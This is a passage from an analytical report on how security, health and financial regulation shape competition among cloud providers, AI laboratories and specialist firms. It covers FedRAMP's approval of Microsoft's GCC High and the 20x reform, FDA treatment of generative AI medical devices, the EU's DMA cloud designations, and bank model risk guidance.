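Agencies can also come to depend on a provider before its approval is complete. Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email, for sensitive government data. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reconstructed how GCC High was approved from internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

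The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon began using it department-wide. FedRAMP started its own review that April. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, and suggested that the company begin with email alone. According to members of the review team, Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, but Microsoft never did. Microsoft replied that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

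In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Justice Department officials took Microsoft's side. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the system's overall security.

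FedRAMP nevertheless approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". Defence contractors had also adopted GCC High, because the Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards.

Microsoft got its FedRAMP approval without supplying all the evidence reviewers had asked for. FedRAMP's rules let agencies use a product during its review, so the longer the review took, the more customers a refusal would have affected. Delay therefore strengthened Microsoft's position, though it could ruin a start-up with no approved product. Microsoft's advantage came from switching costs, as Epic's did in hospital records, and not from an ability to spread compliance costs.

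This one case does not show how FedRAMP would have treated a smaller company with the same gaps in its documents, but a company with few federal customers could not have argued that refusal would disrupt several agencies. Size alone does not explain the outcome, since Amazon and Google were also large and apparently supplied the diagrams.

### The 20x reform and AI assistants

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a new process called 20x, which relies on measurable and largely automated evidence instead of long written descriptions. FedRAMP certifies the service directly, so the company no longer needs a sponsor. *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, by the security assessment firm Schellman, describes sponsorship as historically one of the most significant barriers to entry.

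After a series of pilots, FedRAMP 20x opened to all cloud companies in the summer of 2026. Four classes, A to D, replace the old impact levels, and Class C is closest to the old moderate level. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). It also plans to end existing approvals under that process by the end of 2028, according to *Time for a Change*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Established companies will therefore have to qualify again, so they lose part of the advantage of having already paid to qualify.

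The new rules also protect the reuse of certifications across agencies. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a draft from May, bars agencies from adding their own security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. Without this rule, a company that met FedRAMP's standard might face a different one at each agency, an expense that large companies could more easily bear.

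In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began to give priority to conversational AI products for routine use by federal staff. To qualify, a product needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers, which favored well-known products. The first product on the list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026 that this product and its service for software developers had received moderate-level approval under 20x. Agencies could already use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's approved government cloud, so OpenAI had first reached them partly through Microsoft's approval.

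By November 2026 several kinds of AI company had entered the process, as reported by Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*:

| Company or product | Business | Status under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | AI search | First full Class C certification |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | General AI assistant | Class C certification from the pilot |
| Filevine | Software for legal work | Class C certification from the pilot |
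| Google's Gemini for Government | General AI assistant | Class B certification from the pilot |
| Anthropic | General AI models and assistant | In process |

Perplexity is far smaller than Google, and Filevine is a domain specialist, so the new process is open to more than the largest general providers. Nearly 100 products were on their way to certification. Both facts are evidence that entry has become easier, but they don't yet show that the market is less concentrated, because a certified product may have few users. FedRAMP lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the products from its pilots. The reform had also not reached the most sensitive systems by late 2026, when FedRAMP was still preparing a pilot for Class D, the highest class.

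Faster approval may also mean weaker checks. FedRAMP approved 131 services under the old process in the 2025 fiscal year and cut its final review to under 30 days. ProPublica found that the programme had only about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, and former staff said it had become little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, replied that the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. Agencies often lack the staff to do that. If they come to trust FedRAMP approval less, they may choose familiar providers instead, as some websites may have done under GDPR.

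### Contracts under health privacy law

American health privacy law works through contracts instead of central approval. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital must sign a business associate agreement with an outside company before the company stores or processes patient records for it. The agreement limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches. The company must also get the same commitments from any subcontractor that handles the records.

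Federal officials confirmed in 2016 that cloud companies are covered even if they hold only encrypted records and have no key to read them. That year Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million to settle an investigation. Investigators had found, among other problems, that the university had stored more than 3,000 patients' records with a cloud company without an agreement.

The large cloud companies have made their agreements simple to sign. AWS and Google let customers accept a standard agreement online, and Microsoft includes one in its standard terms. Each agreement covers a list of services, and the customer remains responsible for using them securely. OpenAI and Anthropic also sign agreements, but only for certain business products, not for ordinary consumer accounts. OpenAI has limited its agreement for developers to services that can run without retaining customers'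 data.

This is a much lower barrier to entry than FedRAMP. A start-up needs no sponsor and does not have to wait for a government review, although it still has to pay for the security measures it promises. A company selling software that writes up doctors' notes might sign one agreement with each hospital, one with its cloud provider and one with the AI laboratory whose model it uses.

The last of these gives the laboratory some power over the start-up. If the laboratory releases a new feature but excludes it from the agreement, the start-up cannot use that feature on patient records. The laboratory could then be the first to offer it to hospitals, in its own product. But the start-up can often get the same or a similar model through its cloud company, under the agreement it has already signed, or run an open-weight model on its rented servers. Either choice shifts some of its dependence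 from the laboratory to the cloud company.

### Government and ordinary market shares

If security approval entrenched the leading cloud companies, they should have a larger share of sales to federal agencies than of sales to ordinary customers. The data are too poor to test this. In 2026 GAO judged the federal contracts database too imprecise even to add up agencies' cloud spending.

The number of agencies using each service might have been a substitute, but it would count a small trial the same as a department-wide contract, and FedRAMP stopped publishing these reuse figures in July 2026. Since November, its list of approved services has shown which outside services each product relies on (FedRAMP, 2026). Researchers could use this list to count how many approved products run on each cloud, which would directly measure the dependence that inheritance creates.

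Better figures exist for the wider market. The research firm Synergy estimated that Amazon had 29 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These three shares alone add 1,410 points to the HHI, so the market is at least moderately concentrated. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) puts Amazon's global share at 28 percent.

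The British market is more concentrated. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent of customers' spending. Together they contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, enough to make the market highly concentrated by the American standard. Most of those customers were private businesses that did not need a government-approved cloud, so something other than security approval must explain most of the concentration.

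### Competition findings in Britain and the European Union

The British regulator named several causes. Entering the market requires very large investments in data centres and equipment. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, and differences between their systems make it expensive to adapt software to another cloud. Microsoft also made it more expensive to run some of its software, such as Windows Server, on competitors' clouds. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched providers in a year. The regulator recommended an investigation that could lead to special conduct rules for both companies.

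The European Commission reached similar conclusions on 8 December 2026, when it made AWS and Azure the first cloud services with gatekeeper duties under the Digital Markets Act, according to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported when the Commission announced its preliminary view in June. The Commission instead considered factors such as their size and how hard it is for customers to leave.

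The European Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult to switch cloud providers, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission considers Amazon and Microsoft the largest cloud providers in the EU and says they have led the market for nearly two decades. The Commission described them as important gateways for businesses in sectors including healthcare and finance. Regulators also oversee some cloud companies as critical suppliers to banks.

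Security and privacy rules are not among the main causes of concentration in either set of findings. The findings show that large investments and high switching costs can concentrate the cloud market without a programme like FedRAMP. They do not rule out an effect in the United States, where federal buyers are subject to FedRAMP.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the new European duties, which require them to make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered through their clouds, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue if they do not (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). A separate investigation into whether the Digital Markets Act suits cloud computing is still open. Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court, and Microsoft has criticised the Commission for leaving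 out Google Cloud. Because the duties apply only to the two leaders, some customers who leave may go to Google, another large general provider, instead of to smaller European companies.

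## Frontier AI under medical rules

Whether American medical device law applies to a product depends on the product's purpose, whereas FedRAMP applies to a cloud service whatever an agency uses it for. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, and sometimes from the product's design. One company can therefore sell a language model inside a regulated device while another sells the same model as an ordinary consumer service.

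### Intended use

Suppose a start-up sells an app that asks patients about chest pain and tells them whether to go to hospital. The app is a medical device, so the start-up needs FDA authorization, a quality system and a procedure for reporting injuries. A frontier laboratory's general-purpose assistant may give the same advice, but the laboratory does not sell it for that purpose. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

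Like the shadow banks, the laboratory avoids the cost of complying with the rules. As a result, it cannot advertise its assistant as a way to detect heart attacks or sell it to a hospital that needs an authorized product for that purpose.

Congress has also excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. A researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* expects little change for software that reads images, which is still regulated as a device. The guidance could matter more for software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis. An AI laboratory may therefore be able to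 sell doctors some text tools without authorization, but it has to go through the same process as a specialist radiology company to sell an image reader.

Many companies choose products that avoid the device rules. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit it to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that companies are concentrating on administrative tools until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Stern's finding that pioneers wait longer for approval suggests this caution is reasonable.

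### Who holds authorizations for AI devices

By the end of March 2026, the FDA had authorized 1,524 devices with an AI component, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. Radiology accounts for 1,164 of them, or 76 percent. GE HealthCare has 130 authorizations, Siemens Healthineers 95 and Philips 58. In an earlier ranking, RT Medical listed Canon with 45 and United Imaging with 38, followed by two radiology software specialists, Aidoc with 31 and DeepHealth with 28. The five largest holders all make scanners, and none of the seven is a frontier laboratory.

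These authorizations are spread across many companies. The three leaders have 19 percent of them, and since no other company has more than Philips, the HHI cannot exceed about 440. But a count of authorizations gives a little-used program the same weight as one used in every hospital. Scanner makers can also sell AI as part of the machine, so their share of sales may be much larger than their share of authorizations. They acquired some of their authorized products by buying other companies. GE's total, for example, includes products from Caption Health, MIM Software and other companies it bought.

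Most AI devices reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device. In the second quarter of 2026, 84 of 86 newly listed AI devices used this process, called 510(k), according to Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications. The other two used the De Novo route, in which a maker asks the FDA to put a new kind of device in a lower risk class. The FDA then sets controls that later makers of that kind of device must also meet. An entrant in an established category therefore starts with a published standard and a product to compare its own with, but a general assistant that answers any medical question has no obvious earlier equivalent.

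### The UpDoc clearance

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. Three months earlier, however, the start-up UpDoc had announced clearance of a product that uses large language models to talk to patients.

The likely explanation is in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc's December 2025 clearance. The device helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the formula for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's instructions. UpDoc submitted software tests and a study of whether people could use the product safely, but no clinical study. The company may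 make certain later changes without a new application, provided the dose calculation remains deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), was unsure whether UpDoc's June announcement concerned this clearance or a later one. The law firm McGuireWoods links the announcement to the December clearance. If McGuireWoods is right, the FDA probably classed the product by its dose calculator and did not count the conversation around it as a generative AI device. The FDA also compiles its AI list mainly from terms in public summaries, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, so the list is a poor guide to which devices contain language models.

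UpDoc, a specialist, has apparently bought technology from general providers. Healthcare IT News reported in 2024 that UpDoc used OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud, as well as models from Google. Because the language model does not set the dose, UpDoc could probably replace it more easily than a company whose model makes the diagnosis, which should help UpDoc negotiate prices. The FDA cleared the device in 85 days, so a young company can get a narrow product with a conversational interface cleared quickly.

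### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to adopt its ideas.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four steps:

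1. The software gives information without directing the user, such as a score for future heart disease.
2. It directs the user to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely by itself.

The second axis is the harm that a wrong answer could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust insulin is high risk, although both only provide information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

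Under the FDA's discussion paper, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. If the FDA applied the same reasoning when deciding what counts as a device, it would be harder for general assistants to stay outside the rules, but the agency has not said it will do so. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative functions are devices.

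For products that are devices, the FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of skills such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses and staying within its intended use. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The cheapest option is to run the device on past patients' records, and the most demanding is a prospective clinical trial, which the FDA would not require in every case. Shared tests could help small firms, which would otherwise each have to design their own and persuade the FDA to accept them.

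The FDA would evaluate the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone". The specialist that builds the device therefore has to prove that it is safe, while the laboratory that provides the model has no duty under device law unless it sells a device itself. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, even a strict minimum safety standard could shift profit to the provider if it applied only to the specialist. Competition between laboratories would limit that shift.

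### When the laboratory changes its model

A laboratory can update a model that hundreds of companies use, and a change that improves most answers may make a particular medical product worse. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A contract might require the laboratory to give notice or keep an old version available. A device maker might rerun a fixed set of tests every night and compare the answers.

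Retesting a device costs about the same whatever its sales. If one round costs $150,000 and the laboratory changes its model three times a year, the device maker pays $450,000 a year. That is 22.5 percent of revenue for a company with $2 million in annual sales and under 1 percent for one with $50 million. A laboratory that sold its own medical device could test each update before releasing it, while competing device makers might learn of the change only after its release.

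Open-weight models avoid much of this problem because a device maker that has downloaded one can use the same version for as long as it likes. Open models lag the best closed ones by only a few months on general tests, and a medical device may stay on sale for years, so its maker could value a stable version more than the latest improvements.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would help start-ups, which could pay for part of the evidence from sales instead of investors' money and would lose less if the product failed. Innolitics strongly favours the change, though it sells the kind of monitoring work that would be needed. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

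### Foundation Model Device Master Files

A specialist may know little about how a laboratory trained its model, and the laboratory may not want to reveal its methods to a customer. The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, through which the laboratory would give the FDA confidential information about the model. Device makers could then cite the file with the laboratory's permission. Drug regulation already has a similar arrangement, which lets a capsule manufacturer show the FDA its recipe without showing it to the drug companies that use the capsules.

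A file could cover the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups and the laboratory's promises to announce updates. It would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A file would therefore save a specialist less work than control inheritance does in cloud computing, where the customer can rely on evidence that an assessor has already accepted.

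The saving could still be large enough to affect entry. Suppose a device maker spends $800,000 investigating a model and answering the FDA's questions about it, but only $300,000 if it can cite the laboratory's file. The file costs the laboratory $2 million, and 20 companies use the model.

| | Without a file | With a file |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's cost | $0 | $2 million |
| Cost to each device maker | $800,000 | $300,000 |
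| Cost to 20 device makers | $16 million | $6 million |
| Total | $16 million | $8 million |

A specialist that expected to earn $700,000 before these costs would enter the market only if it could cite a file. If specialists could do so, the number of device makers would probably rise.

A model with a file also gains an advantage over its rivals. A rival of the same quality but without a file would have to be $500,000 cheaper over the life of the device to win the specialist's business. If only one laboratory has a file, it can raise its price by almost that much and take most of the saving. It would recover the $2 million from four customers. A smaller laboratory with three medical customers could not recover it, so files favour the models that already have the most medical users. This could produce the pattern in the first section's hospital software example, where more companies sold products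 but all depended on one model. If several laboratories filed, competition between them would pass more of the saving to the specialists.

Permission to cite a file could become as valuable as permission to connect to AT&T's network once was. A laboratory could refuse it to a specialist whose product competed with its own medical product. The FDA could prevent this by making equal access a condition of its file programme, though it might need new legal powers. Platform companies could submit files too, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A cloud company might therefore prepare one for an open model it hosts, but it would know less about the training data than the model's developer does.

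Laboratories may choose not to file. Medicine is one of many markets for them, and a promise to announce updates would limit how freely they could change a model they sell to everyone. The FDA acknowledges that laboratories have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make files useful. Innolitics suggests that a laboratory could use a file to attract device makers. That incentive would be strongest for a laboratory trying to win medical customers from a leading competitor, provided it expected to win enough of them to justify filing.

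### Comments from industry, doctors and patients

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce submitted one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), on behalf of members that include both device makers and foundation model providers. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before it applies the risk axes. It also argues that neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting should be enough on its own to make a function a device. This approach would make it easier for general assistants to stay outside the rules.

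The Chamber also objects to sharp lines between risk categories, because companies would design products to fall just inside the category with lighter rules. The sales threshold in the earlier example had the same weakness, because firms stayed small to avoid a cost. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general competence. That would suit a specialist with one narrow product better than a laboratory seeking approval for a broad medical assistant, so the Chamber's requests do not all favour the same kind of company.

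Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that medical groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, since the makers are best able to evaluate them. This position doesn't settle who should pay for a failure when a specialist company builds on a laboratory's model. If the specialist pays for everything, start-ups may need expensive insurance. If the laboratory pays for part, it has more reason to make the model safe, but it may refuse to sell to small medical companies.

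Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that it wants more oversight of chatbots, even if their makers do not market them for health. Such oversight would remove much of the cost advantage of general-purpose chatbots.

Established device makers have been less eager for new rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device makers' main American trade group, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated procedures. Rogers found that companies with long experience of the existing process have an advantage under it. They could lose some of it if the FDA replaced that process, but they may also just want to avoid extra paperwork.

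### Reaching patients before authorization

A few generative products can already reach patients under an FDA pilot. The *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* covers devices used in ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions such as diabetes, back pain and depression. A manufacturer can treat ACCESS patients itself or supply its device to another organisation that does. The FDA can agree not to enforce its authorization requirement for a company's device when it is used in ACCESS. The company collects data on patient outcomes, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization later. Devices that could seriously endanger patients are not eligible.

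One participant, Limbic, specialises in mental health software. Its voice agent delivers 20-minute cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by telephone while clinicians review the conversations and can take over. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare*. That is a lot of work for a new company, but Limbic can now earn money while it gathers evidence.

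The FDA plans to choose about 40 American manufacturers for the pilot, roughly ten in each of four clinical areas. The pilot reduces the disadvantage of going first for these manufacturers. Companies outside it still need authorization before selling similar devices, so participants get a head start in sales and data. The pilot accepts finished devices intended for particular conditions, which suits specialists better than laboratories that sell a general model.

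### European device law

In the European Union, too, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a general chatbot can stay outside the rules if its developer does not present it as medical. A company that turns the same model into a diagnostic product becomes the manufacturer of a medical device.

The classes are stricter for software than many American companies are used to. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The regulation has no general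 exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can check, so a text tool that falls outside device rules in the United States may need a certificate in Europe.

Europe is not always harder to enter. In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from its usual review. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petitioner argued that the American process suits AI less well than the European one and that manufacturers often offer fewer functions in the United States as a result. The petitioner wanted lighter American rules, so the comparison is not neutral. A European certificate can cover a broad product if the manufacturer has evidence for all its uses, whereas under 510(k) the product has to resemble an earlier device.

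Devices that need a notified body will also have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028. A device maker can combine some of the work for the two laws. The AI Act also requires a laboratory to give some information to companies that build on its model. This mandatory disclosure may serve part of the purpose of an American master file, which is voluntary. But the information is general and need not cover the model's medical failures.

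### Competition among laboratories, Epic and specialists

The laboratories' largest health business is with consumers and falls mostly outside device law. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare that month, with tools for administrative tasks such as checking insurance coverage. Hospitals generally need business associate agreements, but not FDA authorization, before using such products on patient records.

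Specialists have far fewer users. Limbic has supported 850,000 patients in total. UpDoc had raised $18 million by June 2026 and was starting work with Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. These figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's, because a patient in treatment may bring in far more revenue than a person who asks a free chatbot about a headache.

Software that writes up doctors' notes is a useful test because it usually falls outside the device rules. Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Microsoft had 33 percent of American spending on it, and the start-ups Abridge and Ambience had 30 and 13 percent. Those shares give an HHI of at least 2,158, which indicates a highly concentrated market. Microsoft is a general provider, but it gained its share largely by buying Nuance, a specialist in medical dictation. The frontier laboratories had not taken over this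 market as they did coding, even though they did not need device approval to enter it. Connections to hospital records and long sales negotiations probably protected the specialists more than the FDA did.

Epic could now weaken those specialists. In August 2025 it announced its own note-writing tool, built with Microsoft's technology. Hospitals that already use Epic can add the tool without connecting another company's software. Independent note-writing companies therefore compete with the company that controls access to the records, much as telephone equipment makers competed with AT&T when it controlled the network.

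In radiology, some specialist companies do not depend on the general laboratories. Aidoc, Cognita and Harrison.ai have built their own foundation models to draft reports from scans, and Voio has released an open one, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). These companies have access to large collections of clinical images that are hard for a general laboratory to obtain. The FDA had authorized none of these report-drafting tools by June 2026, although its breakthrough programme has given faster attention to Aidoc and to Radiology Partners, Cognita's parent company. Radiology is a large market with its own kind of data, and Bresnahan and Gambardella expected dedicated technology to do well under those conditions.

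### Forecasts for medical AI

According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance several years later. The forecasts below therefore run to the end of 2028, on the assumption that American device law does not change fundamentally before then.

| Layer | Conditional forecast | Observations that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated devices | If the FDA keeps evaluating each finished device, scanner makers and medical specialists will probably hold more than 90 percent of AI authorizations | A laboratory wins authorization for a broad diagnostic assistant, or buys one of the leading device companies |
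| Models inside devices | If the FDA adopts master files and only a few laboratories submit them, most new devices that converse with patients will probably run on two or three providers' models. Radiology will keep more of its own models | Cloud companies file for open models and device makers use them widely, or device makers find that files save little work |
| Assistants and office software outside device law | If the FDA leaves general chatbots alone, the laboratories will probably keep most consumer use, while Epic takes hospital customers from independent note-writing companies | The FDA begins to treat health answers from general assistants as device functions, or independent companies keep their share in hospitals that use Epic |

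## Frontier AI under financial rules

A bank that buys software to assess loan applications usually has no regulatory approval of the software to rely on, because financial regulators license the bank and not its software. A hospital, by contrast, can buy a diagnostic program that the FDA has already authorised. If the bank's software turns down the wrong people, the regulator holds the bank responsible, even if another company wrote it. The bank protects itself through its contract with the supplier, which might require the supplier to report security breaches, admit the bank's auditors and keep the service running while the bank moves to a competitor.

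An AI laboratory can therefore sell to banks without holding a financial licence, but it has to satisfy each bank separately. How hard that is depends largely on what regulators expect banks to check. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will also place duties directly on makers of credit-scoring software.

### American guidance on model risk

Banks used statistical models to set loan terms and measure trading risks long before language models existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that such a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. In April 2026 these agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

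The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage a chatbot's risks under the general standards for all their activities. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a request for information on banks' use of generative AI, which was still only planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

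The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. This threshold depends on the size of the customer, unlike the exemptions discussed earlier, which depended on the size of the seller. A start-up that sells to small banks may therefore face few questions about its model until it tries to sell to a large bank.

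Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has taken the opposite approach. Its 2023 model risk principles deliberately take account of AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

### Checking a money-laundering tool

Suppose a large American bank buys a tool from a specialist firm to detect money laundering. A conventional machine-learning model scores each payment. A frontier laboratory's language model then reads the records behind the high scores and recommends which cases to close. The guidance covers the scores but not the recommendations. Suppose the bank checks both in the same way, because a wrong recommendation can also leave a crime unreported.

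The bank first records the tool in its *inventory* of models, with its purpose, supplier, version and known limits. The specialist can supply all these details for its own scoring model, but it may know little more about the language model than the laboratory has published.

*Validation* normally comes before first use. The bank's staff examine how the tool works and what data went into it, and compare its answers with known outcomes. They might run it on 10,000 old cases, 500 of which investigators had reported to the authorities. If the tool recommends closing 20 of those 500, it misses 4 percent.

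A bank can run this test on a closed model because it needs only the model's answers. But its staff cannot look through the training data to see whether the model has learned to associate certain nationalities with crime. They can change the nationality in otherwise identical records and see whether the recommendation changes, but this finds only the patterns they think to look for. The guidance accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods. It suggests comparing a model's results with another model's when the theory behind the first is impractical to assess, so a bank may want access to a second model even if it uses that model only for comparison.

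The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, criticism of the tool by independent experts with enough authority to get it changed. They could reject the tool, require a person to approve every closed case, or ask the specialist to correct a fault. But if the fault is in the language model, the specialist cannot retrain it, and the laboratory may not want to alter a general product for one bank.

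Once the tool is in use, the bank has to keep monitoring it, since criminals change their methods and the laboratory may change its model. With 500 reported cases, the margin of error on a 4 percent miss rate is about 1.7 percentage points, so a new sample of that size could easily fail to show that an update had raised the rate to 5 percent. A bigger sample would help, but a smaller bank might not have even 500 such cases.

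British financial firms report much the same problem. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) describes a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey in which 54 percent of respondents had difficulty applying model risk principles to vendors' models. Only 24 percent reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77 percent for those they built. To oversee vendors' systems, 81 percent relied on the vendors' assurances and contracts.

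These checks could also shift some lending from banks to lenders outside bank supervision, which can adopt AI tools without them. Mortgage lending moved to such firms after 2008.

### Why supplier checks may favour large vendors

A bank that has to rely on a vendor's claims will care a good deal about who the vendor is. According to the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, American regulators expect a bank to manage a vendor through a "life cycle" of planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Due diligence may mean asking for several years of accounts, which a start-up founded last year cannot produce, as well as an outside auditor's security report, proof of insurance and a plan for recovering from a breakdown.

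Much of the vendor's cost, such as audits and the staff who answer banks' questions, is fixed, so a vendor with 200 bank customers can spend much less of it per customer than one with four. A bank also has a financial reason to buy from its existing suppliers. If checking a new supplier costs the bank $150,000 and adding a product from an existing one costs $30,000, a newcomer's product has to be cheaper by $120,000, or better by an equivalent amount. Large banks commonly have contracts with Amazon, Microsoft or Google already. A laboratory or a specialist can avoid part of this disadvantage by selling through one of those companies' clouds, but it then depends on that company.

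The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The survey figures above do not separate large vendors from small ones. Websites favoured the largest vendors after GDPR, but they hardly examined their vendors, whereas a bank's specialists may notice that a small company has the better product. Some financial rules also discourage concentration. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank to consider whether a new contract for an important service would make it too dependent on one supplier.

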